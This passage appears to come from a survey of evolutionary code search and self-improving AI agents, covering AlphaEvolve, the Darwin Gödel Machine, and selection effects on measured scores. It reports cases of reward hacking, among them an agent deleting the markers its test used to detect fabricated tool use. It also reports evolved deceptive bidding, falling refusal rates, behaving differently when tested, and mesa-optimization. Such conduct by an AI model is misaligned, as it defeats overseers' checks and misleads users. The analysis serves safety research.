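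The edits were also large. Between 86% and 94% of them covered more than four fifths of the code the model was allowed to change, so a "mutation" often amounted to rewriting the program using the old version as a reference. Rewriting can move a search past regions where small changes don't affect the score. A language model can also combine ideas from several programs, whereas joining half of one program to half of another rarely produces one that runs.

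Programs still get harder to improve as they get better. On one packing problem, refining edits improved 74% of parents from the weakest quarter of the population but only 13% of those from the strongest quarter.

The model's rewriting can change a population without any selection, as in the experiments on cooperation among language models. Rising scores are therefore not good evidence that selection is causing the improvement.

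### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is the one that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program, and an evaluator, which is a program that computes the fitness function. Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The evaluator checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, and adds up the radii. One cycle then works like this:

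1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database, favouring programs with high scores, and a few other programs to show alongside it.
2. It puts them into a prompt with the problem description, and a language model replies with an edit to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores the result.
4. If the program is correct and scores well, AlphaEvolve stores it with its score, and it can become a parent in a later cycle.

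If every parent came from the top of the ranking, the population would soon consist of near-copies. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve can divide programs into separate populations called islands, or use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to speed up computing on encrypted data, describes both methods.

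The cycle runs without people, but people have to set the goal. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

### From FunSearch to its successors

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single function inside a program that people had written. Its best-known result was on the problem of choosing as many points as possible, with no three in a line, from an eight-dimensional grid that is three points wide in every direction. Lines may wrap around the edges. The evolved function ranked the points, and a fixed program went down the ranking and added each point that did not form a line with two already chosen. This gave a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

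AlphaEvolve can evolve whole programs. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counts thirteen mathematical problems on which it succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch. AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a faster way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with $7^2 = 49$. *AlphaEvolve* reports a method that needs 48, and reports improvements to 14 matrix multiplication algorithms in all. Google DeepMind (2025) also used the system to make its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

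DeepMind kept AlphaEvolve's code private, so other groups built their own versions. ShinkaEvolve is designed to need fewer tests, and EvoX, from 2026, changes its own search strategy during a run. ThetaEvolve also trains the language model while it searches. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it packed the 26 circles with radii adding up to 2.63598, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. CodeEvolve matched ThetaEvolve's total for about 6 dollars. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, but did clearly worse on two problems about mathematical inequalities.

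### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

They started with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and some code that let it run commands and edit files. The language model stayed fixed, and the agent rewrote the code around it. Each round had four steps:

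1. The program picked a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raised an agent's chance and existing offspring lowered it, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent read the records of its own test results, proposed one new feature and added it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent took a coding test, which began with 10 tasks and went on to more if it did well.
4. The archive kept the new agent if it could still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

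After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in software projects, while the first agent solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files, to attempt a task several times, and to have a language model choose the best attempt.

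A small part of the apparent gain came from luck or from fitting particular tasks. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full test. Much of the improvement still carried over to a different benchmark and a newer language model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the first agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19%.

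Zhang and colleagues also tested what the parts of the method contributed. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When each agent could build only on the latest one, a bad change held back everything after it. With the archive, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

Agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Later systems changed both the rules and what agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley Gödel Machine judges a parent by the combined test results of the parent and all its descendants. If an agent passed 4 of its own 10 tests but it and its descendants together passed 60 of 100, its success rate counts as 60%. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), HyperAgents also lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

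A better score did not always mean a better agent. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to try to stop models from making things up. Lo and Zhao (2026) recount in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use. The archive's record of every change makes such a trick easier to trace but does not prevent it.

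### Evolving the judges as well

Some work, such as a scientific paper, has no automatic test of its quality. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) therefore evolved AI judges together with the agents they judge. As in Digital Red Queen, the standard can rise as the population improves, but here the judges must also agree with outside evidence.

The search runs in stages, and one fixed judge scores all the agents in each stage. Meanwhile, new judges evolve, and the program tests them on cases with known answers, such as papers that people have accepted or rejected. The judge that does best on these cases becomes the judge for the next stage. The program then deletes the scores that depended on the old judge, because scores from different judges are not comparable.

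If $Q$ is a judge's true accuracy on the known cases and every estimate of it is within $\eta$ of the truth, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

When each judge's accuracy is estimated to within 2 percentage points, a new judge can be at most 4 points less accurate than the one it replaces. This limit applies only to the kinds of cases that the known answers cover.

On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, an evolving code reviewer worked alongside the ordinary tests. The best agent solved 82.1% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for a similar search without the reviewer and 68.8% for the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, at the same effort setting. (The evolved agents' scores are all multiples of 1/28. That would fit a test of only 28 tasks, in which case the reviewer's advantage was two tasks.)

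The evidence is weaker where no objective test exists. AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the new method's writer and 21.8% from the older method's writer, at about equal cost. But the strictest of the four reviewers accepted only 2% and 1%, respectively. In mathematics, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system for olympiad problems. This lead disappeared when the team left out its own evolved grader, and the human-designed system produced more perfect proofs.

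Evolving the judges can also correct a known bias. A reviewer from the older method accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that earlier judges had accepted, and rewarded new judges for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions.

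### How much does evolution itself contribute?

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. Repeated sampling gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, prompts it to write new ones, and repeats this for a few rounds. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs to build on.

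On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of 20 dollars each, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and repeated sampling did so on four. On ten programming problems without known perfect solutions, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. These results make it doubtful that elaborate selection rules are worth having, although the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem.

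Assumpção and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by removing parts of CodeEvolve. They compared the full system with a simpler evolutionary version and a "no evolution" version, running each three times. When packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve. With 26 circles, the simpler version needed more than twice as many tests to catch up. The full system produced the best single run on every problem, though not always the best average.

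The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they removed different parts of the evolutionary process. CodeEvolve's "no evolution" version never shows the model an earlier attempt, so it resembles repeated sampling. Its poor results show that building on earlier programs helps, but not that those programs must have scored well. Sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs, which may be why it did well. Neither study compared sequential sampling with the full CodeEvolve system.

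The models also differed. Most of CodeEvolve's tests used a small open model, while Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the simple methods. A stronger model may write a good program within a few attempts, leaving less for evolution to improve. ShinkaEvolve may also have been a weak baseline. When Assumpção and colleagues ran it and two other evolutionary systems on the small model, ShinkaEvolve had the worst average on eight of nine problems.

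How people set up the problem can matter more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best circle packing in all three runs with them and in one of three without them.

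Records of individual runs also suggest that evolution wastes a lot of effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems. About 30% of the lines added by edits were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Although each run had 100 rounds, the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the first one. On mathematical problems, the team took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 tests each. In 13 cases, this equalled or beat the run's final result. Many late gains therefore seem to come from adjusting numbers, which a much simpler method can do.

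Some results still suggest that a long search can help. One of the nine problems is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while sequential sampling reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so its selection method may not explain its higher result. Gideoni and colleagues cite a later study in which a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, even with hundreds of dollars per experiment. Overall, building on earlier attempts clearly helps, but choosing parents by score probably adds little when the model is strong and the budget is small.

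### What bad adaptation costs

Lo and Zhao ask more generally how much faster a population adapts when its members can learn and search instead of relying on selection alone. In their model, each individual chooses between actions A and B. In each generation, one action is right for everyone. Individuals that chose it leave $m$ offspring each, and the rest leave none. Action A is right with probability $p$, and a lineage's members choose A with probability $f$.

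A large lineage therefore grows by a factor of $mf$ when A is right and $m(1-f)$ when B is right. Growth multiplies over generations, so what counts in the long run is the average logarithm of these factors:

$$I_p(f) = \ln m + p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is largest when $f = p$. If A is right 80% of the time, 80% of the lineage should choose it. A lineage that always chose A would do best in most generations, but it would die out the first time B was right.

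The growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently is

$$R_p(f) = I_p(p) - I_p(f) = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

This is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a lineage that chooses A half the time when it should do so 80% of the time,

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

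The loss is measured in nats, units based on natural logarithms. A lineage with a loss of 0.19 nats multiplies each generation by a factor about 18% smaller than a perfectly adapted lineage does, so after ten generations it is typically about a seventh of the size of the perfectly adapted one.

### Selection, learning and search compared

Suppose the environment changes, so that the right frequency moves from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$. A small share $q_0$ of the population already behaves correctly, and everyone else still follows the old frequency. Lo and Zhao compare three ways to adapt:

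- **Darwinian.** Nobody changes behaviour. The correct lineage spreads because it grows faster, with an advantage of $\Delta = R_{p_{\text{new}}}(p_{\text{old}})$ per generation.
- **Lamarckian.** The other lineage also learns and passes on what it has learned. Each generation closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between its behaviour and the right one.
- **Agent-directed.** Before learning, the agent also generates $n$ variants of itself. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, between 0 and $\rho$, and an evaluator picks the best.

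In the long run, the population's loss shrinks exponentially at these rates:

$$\kappa_D = 2\Delta, \qquad \kappa_L = -2\ln(1-\lambda), \qquad \kappa_A = \kappa_L + 2G_n(\rho)$$

$G_n(\rho)$ is the average gain from the best of $n$ variants. The factors of 2 appear because halving a small error in behaviour cuts the lost growth to about a quarter.

Agent-directed adaptation is always faster than Lamarckian in this model if the agent generates at least one variant. Lamarckian adaptation is faster than Darwinian only if

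$$\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

When the right frequency moves from 0.5 to 0.8, $\Delta$ is 0.19, so learning has to close more than 17.5% of the gap per generation. The same ranking holds for the expected time to adapt if the target is strict enough and some but not all individuals start with the right behaviour.

Lo and Zhao simulated a move from 0.4 to 0.6, with one individual in 10,000 correct at the start, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The table gives the average number of generations until only part of the original loss remained.

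| Loss remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the correct lineage starts out rare. Making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations, and if nobody behaves correctly at the start, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation. With learning, adaptation no longer depends on how common the correct lineage is at the start, but slow learning can make adaptation slower than selection alone. With $\lambda = 0.01$, Lamarckian adaptation took 223 generations to reach 1%, compared with 145 for selection alone. The learners improve enough to weaken selection against them, then take a long time to learn the rest of the correct behavior.

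More variants always help, but by less and less. If one variant can close the whole gap ($\rho = 1$), then

$$G_n(1) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$$

which is 2.9 for 10 variants and 5.2 for 100. If a variant can close at most half the gap, $G_n$ never exceeds 0.69 however many there are. An agent that wants to keep costs down should therefore search less on harder problems. When each variant costs a twentieth as much as a generation of learning and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best number is nine for $\rho = 1$, three for $\rho = 0.2$ and zero for $\rho = 0.005$.

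If speed matters more than cost, the agent should generate as many variants as it can. Lo and Zhao's example is a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which OpenAI announced in September 2026 as a proposed solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 agents worked at once and built on each other's promising results. They found the proof in 88 hours and checked it by computer in another 17.

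Part of the ranking follows from the model's assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best one. Under these assumptions, search can only help. Real edits are less reliable, as CodeEvolve's records show. The comparison also counts generations rather than computation. The condition on learning and the limit on what extra variants can add are more informative than the ranking.

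### Searching towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then consider a wrong evaluator, with which search and learning move the agent towards a frequency $\tilde p$ instead of $p_{\text{new}}$. The agent's loss measured against $\tilde p$ still shrinks at the rate $\kappa_L + 2G_n(\rho)$, as it would with a correct evaluator. But its true loss approaches $R_{p_{\text{new}}}(\tilde p)$, which is greater than zero.

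The harm depends on the error. An agent that starts at 0.5 when the right frequency is 0.8 loses 0.19 nats. If the evaluator rewards 0.7, the loss falls to 0.03, and a faster search is still useful. If the evaluator rewards 0.3, the loss rises to 0.53. If it rewards 0.95, the agent improves as it approaches 0.8, then gets worse and ends with a loss of 0.14. The evaluator's score rises steadily in all three cases.

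Natural selection can eventually correct the population if some individuals behave correctly and real outcomes decide who reproduces. The correction is slowest when the evaluator is only slightly wrong, because the correct lineage then has only a small advantage. A correct lineage that starts as one individual in 10,000 needs about 360 generations to reach half the population against agents that have settled at 0.7, but only about 17 against agents at 0.3.

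In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evaluator's score also largely determines which programs have descendants, so this correction is missing. If the score rewards the wrong behaviour, generating more variants only makes the population reach that behaviour sooner.

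## Selection rewards what is measured

In Lo and Zhao's model, a wrong evaluator can make a population worse while its scores rise. In practice, people usually choose a wrong target by mistake, by writing a score that seems to capture what they want. Selection favours anything that raises the score, including tricks nobody thought of. It can also change traits that the score doesn't measure. Both effects can happen without any agent intending them, and whether evolved agents come to have goals of their own is a separate question.

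### Three ways to pass a test

Researchers who run evolutionary algorithms have long told each other stories about this. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 of them, chosen from 90 submissions, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They picked striking cases, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. Three of the stories have quite different causes.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. These were a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. Neither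 score measured whether a creature pushed itself off the ground, which is what Krcah had in mind.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the plane and pilot, which was a reasonable measure, but the simulator had a flaw. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force that would presumably have torn a real aircraft apart, but the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator sometimes recorded no force.

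Charles Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently when he tested them. They were small self-copying programs that, like those in Avida, ran faster if they performed certain tasks. In one experiment, he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. They therefore passed the test, and copied themselves quickly once they were back in the population.

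The organisms were far too simple to have any idea of a test, even though their behavior looks like deception. Some mutants happened to stop when they received the test inputs, and the system deleted the fast ones that didn't. Ofria had unintentionally selected for organisms whose speed didn't show up in the test.

### How an unselected trait moves

Even an accurate score can have side effects, because traits are often linked. Animal breeders use the breeder's equation to predict how far a trait will move under selection. The biologist Russell Lande gave a version for several traits in 1979:

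$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\Delta\bar z$ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The list $\beta$ gives the strength of selection on each trait, which is how much relative fitness rises per unit of that trait when the other traits stay the same. $G$ is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. For two traits, the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar z_1 = G_{11}\beta_1 + G_{12}\beta_2, \qquad \Delta \bar z_2 = G_{12}\beta_1 + G_{22}\beta_2$$

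If selection acts only on the first trait, $\beta_2$ is zero, but the second trait still changes by $G_{12}\beta_1$. This is a correlated response, like the growth of the brain in González-Forero's model.

The result follows from the Price equation. If offspring inherit both traits exactly, the second trait's average changes by its covariance with fitness. If fitness depends only on the first trait, so that $w = 1 + \beta_1(z_1 - \bar z_1)$, this covariance is $\beta_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2)$.

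Suppose we measure both traits in standard deviations, their heritable correlation is 0.8, and selection on the first is −0.5. The first trait then falls by 0.5 per generation and the second by 0.4. A breeder who wants to keep the second trait where it is can add selection of +0.4 on it. The second trait then stays put, but the first falls by only 0.18, about a third as fast. So breeders can protect a linked trait if they know about it, can measure it and accept slower progress. (The equation is most reliable over a few generations, because selection and mutation also change $G$.)

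### A market that charged for words

Pilgrim and colleagues produced a correlated response in a simulated market of language-model agents. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round, all agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

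In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, errors carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt for a replacement. Neither the agents nor the Claude model that rewrote the prompts ever learned the payment rule or how well the agents had done.

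The program ran each market ten times for 25 rounds. It also ran a neutral version without payments, in which it replaced two agents per round with rewritten copies of other agents, all chosen at random. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
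| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At the start, an agent with average accuracy lost about 215 units per round in the first market, and an agent that wrote an average number of tokens lost about 209 in the second. Either would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. At the end, the average agent in the second market was still losing money, so agents were still under pressure to write less.

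By the last rounds, prompts in the first market contained lines like "Double-check your calculations", and prompts in the second contained lines like "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

### What the control and the correlation add

The neutral version shows how much Claude's rewriting alone may have changed the agents. Compared with this baseline, final accuracy was significantly higher under fines, while both final accuracy and token use were significantly lower under token charges. Token use rose under fines, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute the rise to selection.

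The control suggests that rewriting alone could explain about half of the gain in accuracy under fines. The true share is probably smaller, because the market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, so its prompts were rewritten fewer times than the control's. The collapse under token charges is stronger evidence of selection, since any bias from rewriting seems to have worked against it.

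Average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as high without selection (0.78), so it comes from the model rather than the markets. Language models generally do better at this kind of arithmetic when they write out the steps. The second market selected against token use and did not select on accuracy, so the breeder's equation predicts that accuracy will fall. It can't predict by how much, because the 0.82 is a correlation in agents' behaviour and doesn't measure how much of that behaviour passed to a rewritten prompt.

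Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew about this link, so the collapse was predictable. The experiment therefore can't show how often selection will bring out links that nobody expected, which is the more worrying possibility. The market also paid in full for wrong answers. Most customers would stop paying for a calculator that is wrong 90% of the time, but in many jobs the work is hard to check or nobody checks it. The team did not test a market that priced both accuracy and tokens. The agents became useless rather than dangerous, so the result is little evidence of whether markets would select for harmful behaviour.

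### Training a model to win an audience

Truthfulness could suffer in the same way if false claims help a message win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model simulated 20 people, who chose between two versions of each message, and they trained the writing models on the winning versions. In a second method, the writing models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

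With the second method, posts by the model Qwen beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Sales pitches by Llama, the other model, won 55.9% of the time, and misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. Human readers also preferred Llama's trained pitches, in 56.2% of 925 choices. (The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods.)

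Undesirable content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were for Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with one method and to 5.5% with the other. Because El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, some of the increases may have come from the extra training rather than from selection. Training on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the two effects, much as the neutral version did in the arithmetic market.

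### Agents that rewrite themselves

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that change their own instructions. Two agents competed for a contract by describing what they could offer. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the agents wrote, and an auditor, who knew their real abilities and counted false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once. The team tested six models in 50 scenarios.

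When the instructions did not mention deception, the models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the rewrite and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of turns with a false claim also rose for every model, for instance from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

But the agents had already made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before they rewrote their instructions, so the rewrite mostly strengthened an existing habit. The extra deception may not explain the extra wins. Qwen's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, while its false claims per session rose only from 3.62 to 3.74. Agents told to rewrite their instructions to be more honest could also win, and Gemini then won every contract. The auditor still found false claims in about 40% of turns, so this isn't good evidence that honesty wins.

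Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that once it is common, a rare alternative can't displace it. To test this, they would need to introduce a few honest agents into a population of deceivers and see whether honesty spreads. Their experiment had no such population and only one round of adaptation.

No arithmetic agent changed its prompt, but the population changed because the program removed some agents and copied others. In the bidding experiment, individual agents changed, and the program did not choose which ones to copy. In the Price equation, the collapse in accuracy belongs to the selection term and the bidders' change to the transmission term. El and Zou's method falls between the two, because the audience selected messages and training then changed a single model.

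This difference affects what people can do about the problem. A bidder that rewrites its instructions also writes down its reflections, which people can read. In these reflections, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns. In the arithmetic market, each agent was just following its prompt, so there was no plan to discover. To understand why accuracy fell, someone would have to look at the payment rule and which agents went bankrupt.

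### Losing safety while improving

A score for useful work usually doesn't measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to safety traits like this when agents improve themselves. One coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had stored in its memory strategies drawn from ordinary software repairs. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the team told the agent to treat its memories only as reference, refusals rose to 66.9%.

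In another test, a program searched for the workflow that scored best on coding problems. The winning workflow generated three answers, then used the model to pick or combine them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to prefer detailed answers, which is useful for ordinary requests but favours the most harmful answer when the request is harmful. The drop in refusals, like the fall in arithmetic accuracy, was a side effect of selecting for something else.

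Safety can also fail suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it gave an unjustified refund, received a high rating and began to give refunds much too freely.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-improving personal assistants with copies that couldn't change themselves. In some cases, an assistant learned a habit that helped with one task but later caused harm in another, for example by sharing private information too widely. The unchanged copies avoided these failures. This is good evidence that self-improvement can cause such failures, but it does not show how common they are, because the team searched specifically for tasks that only the self-improving assistant handled unsafely.

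Checking every new version may not solve the problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that each generation can pass its own check while the series crosses a safety boundary. Suppose a developer rejects any version whose refusal rate on harmful requests is at least 2 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. Twenty successive versions that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, but the refusal rate would fall by 30 points in total.

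### Measuring risk along a lineage

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring risk at four levels: a single version, the change from one version to the next, the whole series of changes, and all the systems descended from a version or trained on its output. Comparing versions requires using the same tests and the same judge each time. Comparing each version with the original, as well as with its predecessor, would catch the slow decline in the example above.

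They also suggest a way to find out whether selection itself favours risky changes. Let $r_k$ be the measured risk of candidate $k$, $q_k$ its share of the proposals and $p_k$ its share after selection. The risk added by selection is

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

If a system proposes two changes, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time, the average risk is 20%. Always choosing the riskier change raises the risk by 10 percentage points, to 30%.

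This formula is the selection term of the Price equation, with risk as the trait. With $w_k = p_k/q_k$ as the candidate's relative fitness, it equals the covariance between $w$ and $r$ among the proposals. A positive value means the selection rule favours risk. If the value is zero and the system still becomes more dangerous, the new proposals must be riskier than their parents, and developers should look at how the system generates them.

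Developers would have to keep and test rejected candidates to calculate this, which adds extra work. Gong and colleagues offer a framework but no new experiments. The formula also works only for risks that someone has thought to measure.

### Do better tests solve it?

Improving the score often helps. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted. They report that researchers eventually fixed the system by changing its score or forbidding certain behaviour. As the breeder's equation suggests, developers can also add a linked trait, such as accuracy or refusal, to the score. But a corrected score can have its own loophole, as Krcah's second score did, and developers can't add a trait they haven't noticed.

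Scores can also go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that had to check a user's permission before acting. Some programs saved time by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's credential changed. This was safe until the team added a rule letting someone else withdraw permission without changing the credential. In 22 of 48 runs, the search kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old score, although the archive contained a correct program.

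When the team retested the archived programs under the new rule and continued the search, none of the selected programs failed the updated safety tests. Retesting mattered a great deal, but independent tests that the search had never used still found unsafe behaviour in three of the 48.

Detecting a fault does not automatically stop it either. In 14 cases, the program in use and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Under the common rule of keeping the current program if no replacement passes, the unsafe program kept running. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14 cases. This is an easy precaution, but it works only if an old version is still safe under the current rules.

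A hidden test also loses value if developers use it repeatedly to decide which programs to keep, because it then becomes part of the fitness function. If an unsafe program has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who generates unsafe programs until one passes will need about 20 attempts on average.

Varied environments can remove some shortcuts. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, neural networks were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Safe and poisonous items always alternated, so the networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating, without learning to tell the foods apart. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

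Ofria tried a similar remedy by giving his test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some organisms then only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards.

Ofria finally succeeded by measuring copying speed in the population itself. His system followed each lineage and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. He could do this because he knew exactly which trait he wanted to hold steady and could observe every organism all the time. Developers can rarely watch agents in the real world that closely, and if a single failure could do serious harm, they can't wait for it to appear in use.

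## Whether evolved agents adopt the goal they were selected for

Selection can fail because people select for the wrong thing, as Krcah did when he scored jumping creatures by the height of one block. It can also fail when people select for the right thing but get an agent that pursues something else. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to collect a coin in a simple video game. They rewarded it for collecting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it.

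The two failures differ in how the designers would judge an agent that pursued the score perfectly in every situation. If they would dislike the result, they chose the wrong score. If they would be happy with that agent but not with the one they have, their agent has a different goal. Here, an outcome counts as an agent's goal if the agent changes its actions when reaching that outcome requires different ones. This modest definition can apply even if AI systems have no goals of their own, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry suspects. The running agent did not change course when the coin moved, so collecting the coin was not its goal.

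### The human case

Humans are the best-known example of the second failure. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. In many countries women now have fewer than two children on average, though most families could afford to raise more. Very few men try to donate to as many sperm banks as possible, though that would be an easy way to have many descendants. People want sex, food, status, and happy children. Those desires used to lead to descendants fairly reliably, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children.

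Evan Hubinger and colleagues built an argument about AI on this case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the training algorithm the base optimizer because it searches for network parameters that score well. If the resulting network also searches, for example by comparing plans and choosing the one that best meets some objective, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the training objective, because training checks only how the network behaves. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two objectives match. In the human case, evolution is the base optimizer and a person is the mesa-optimizer.

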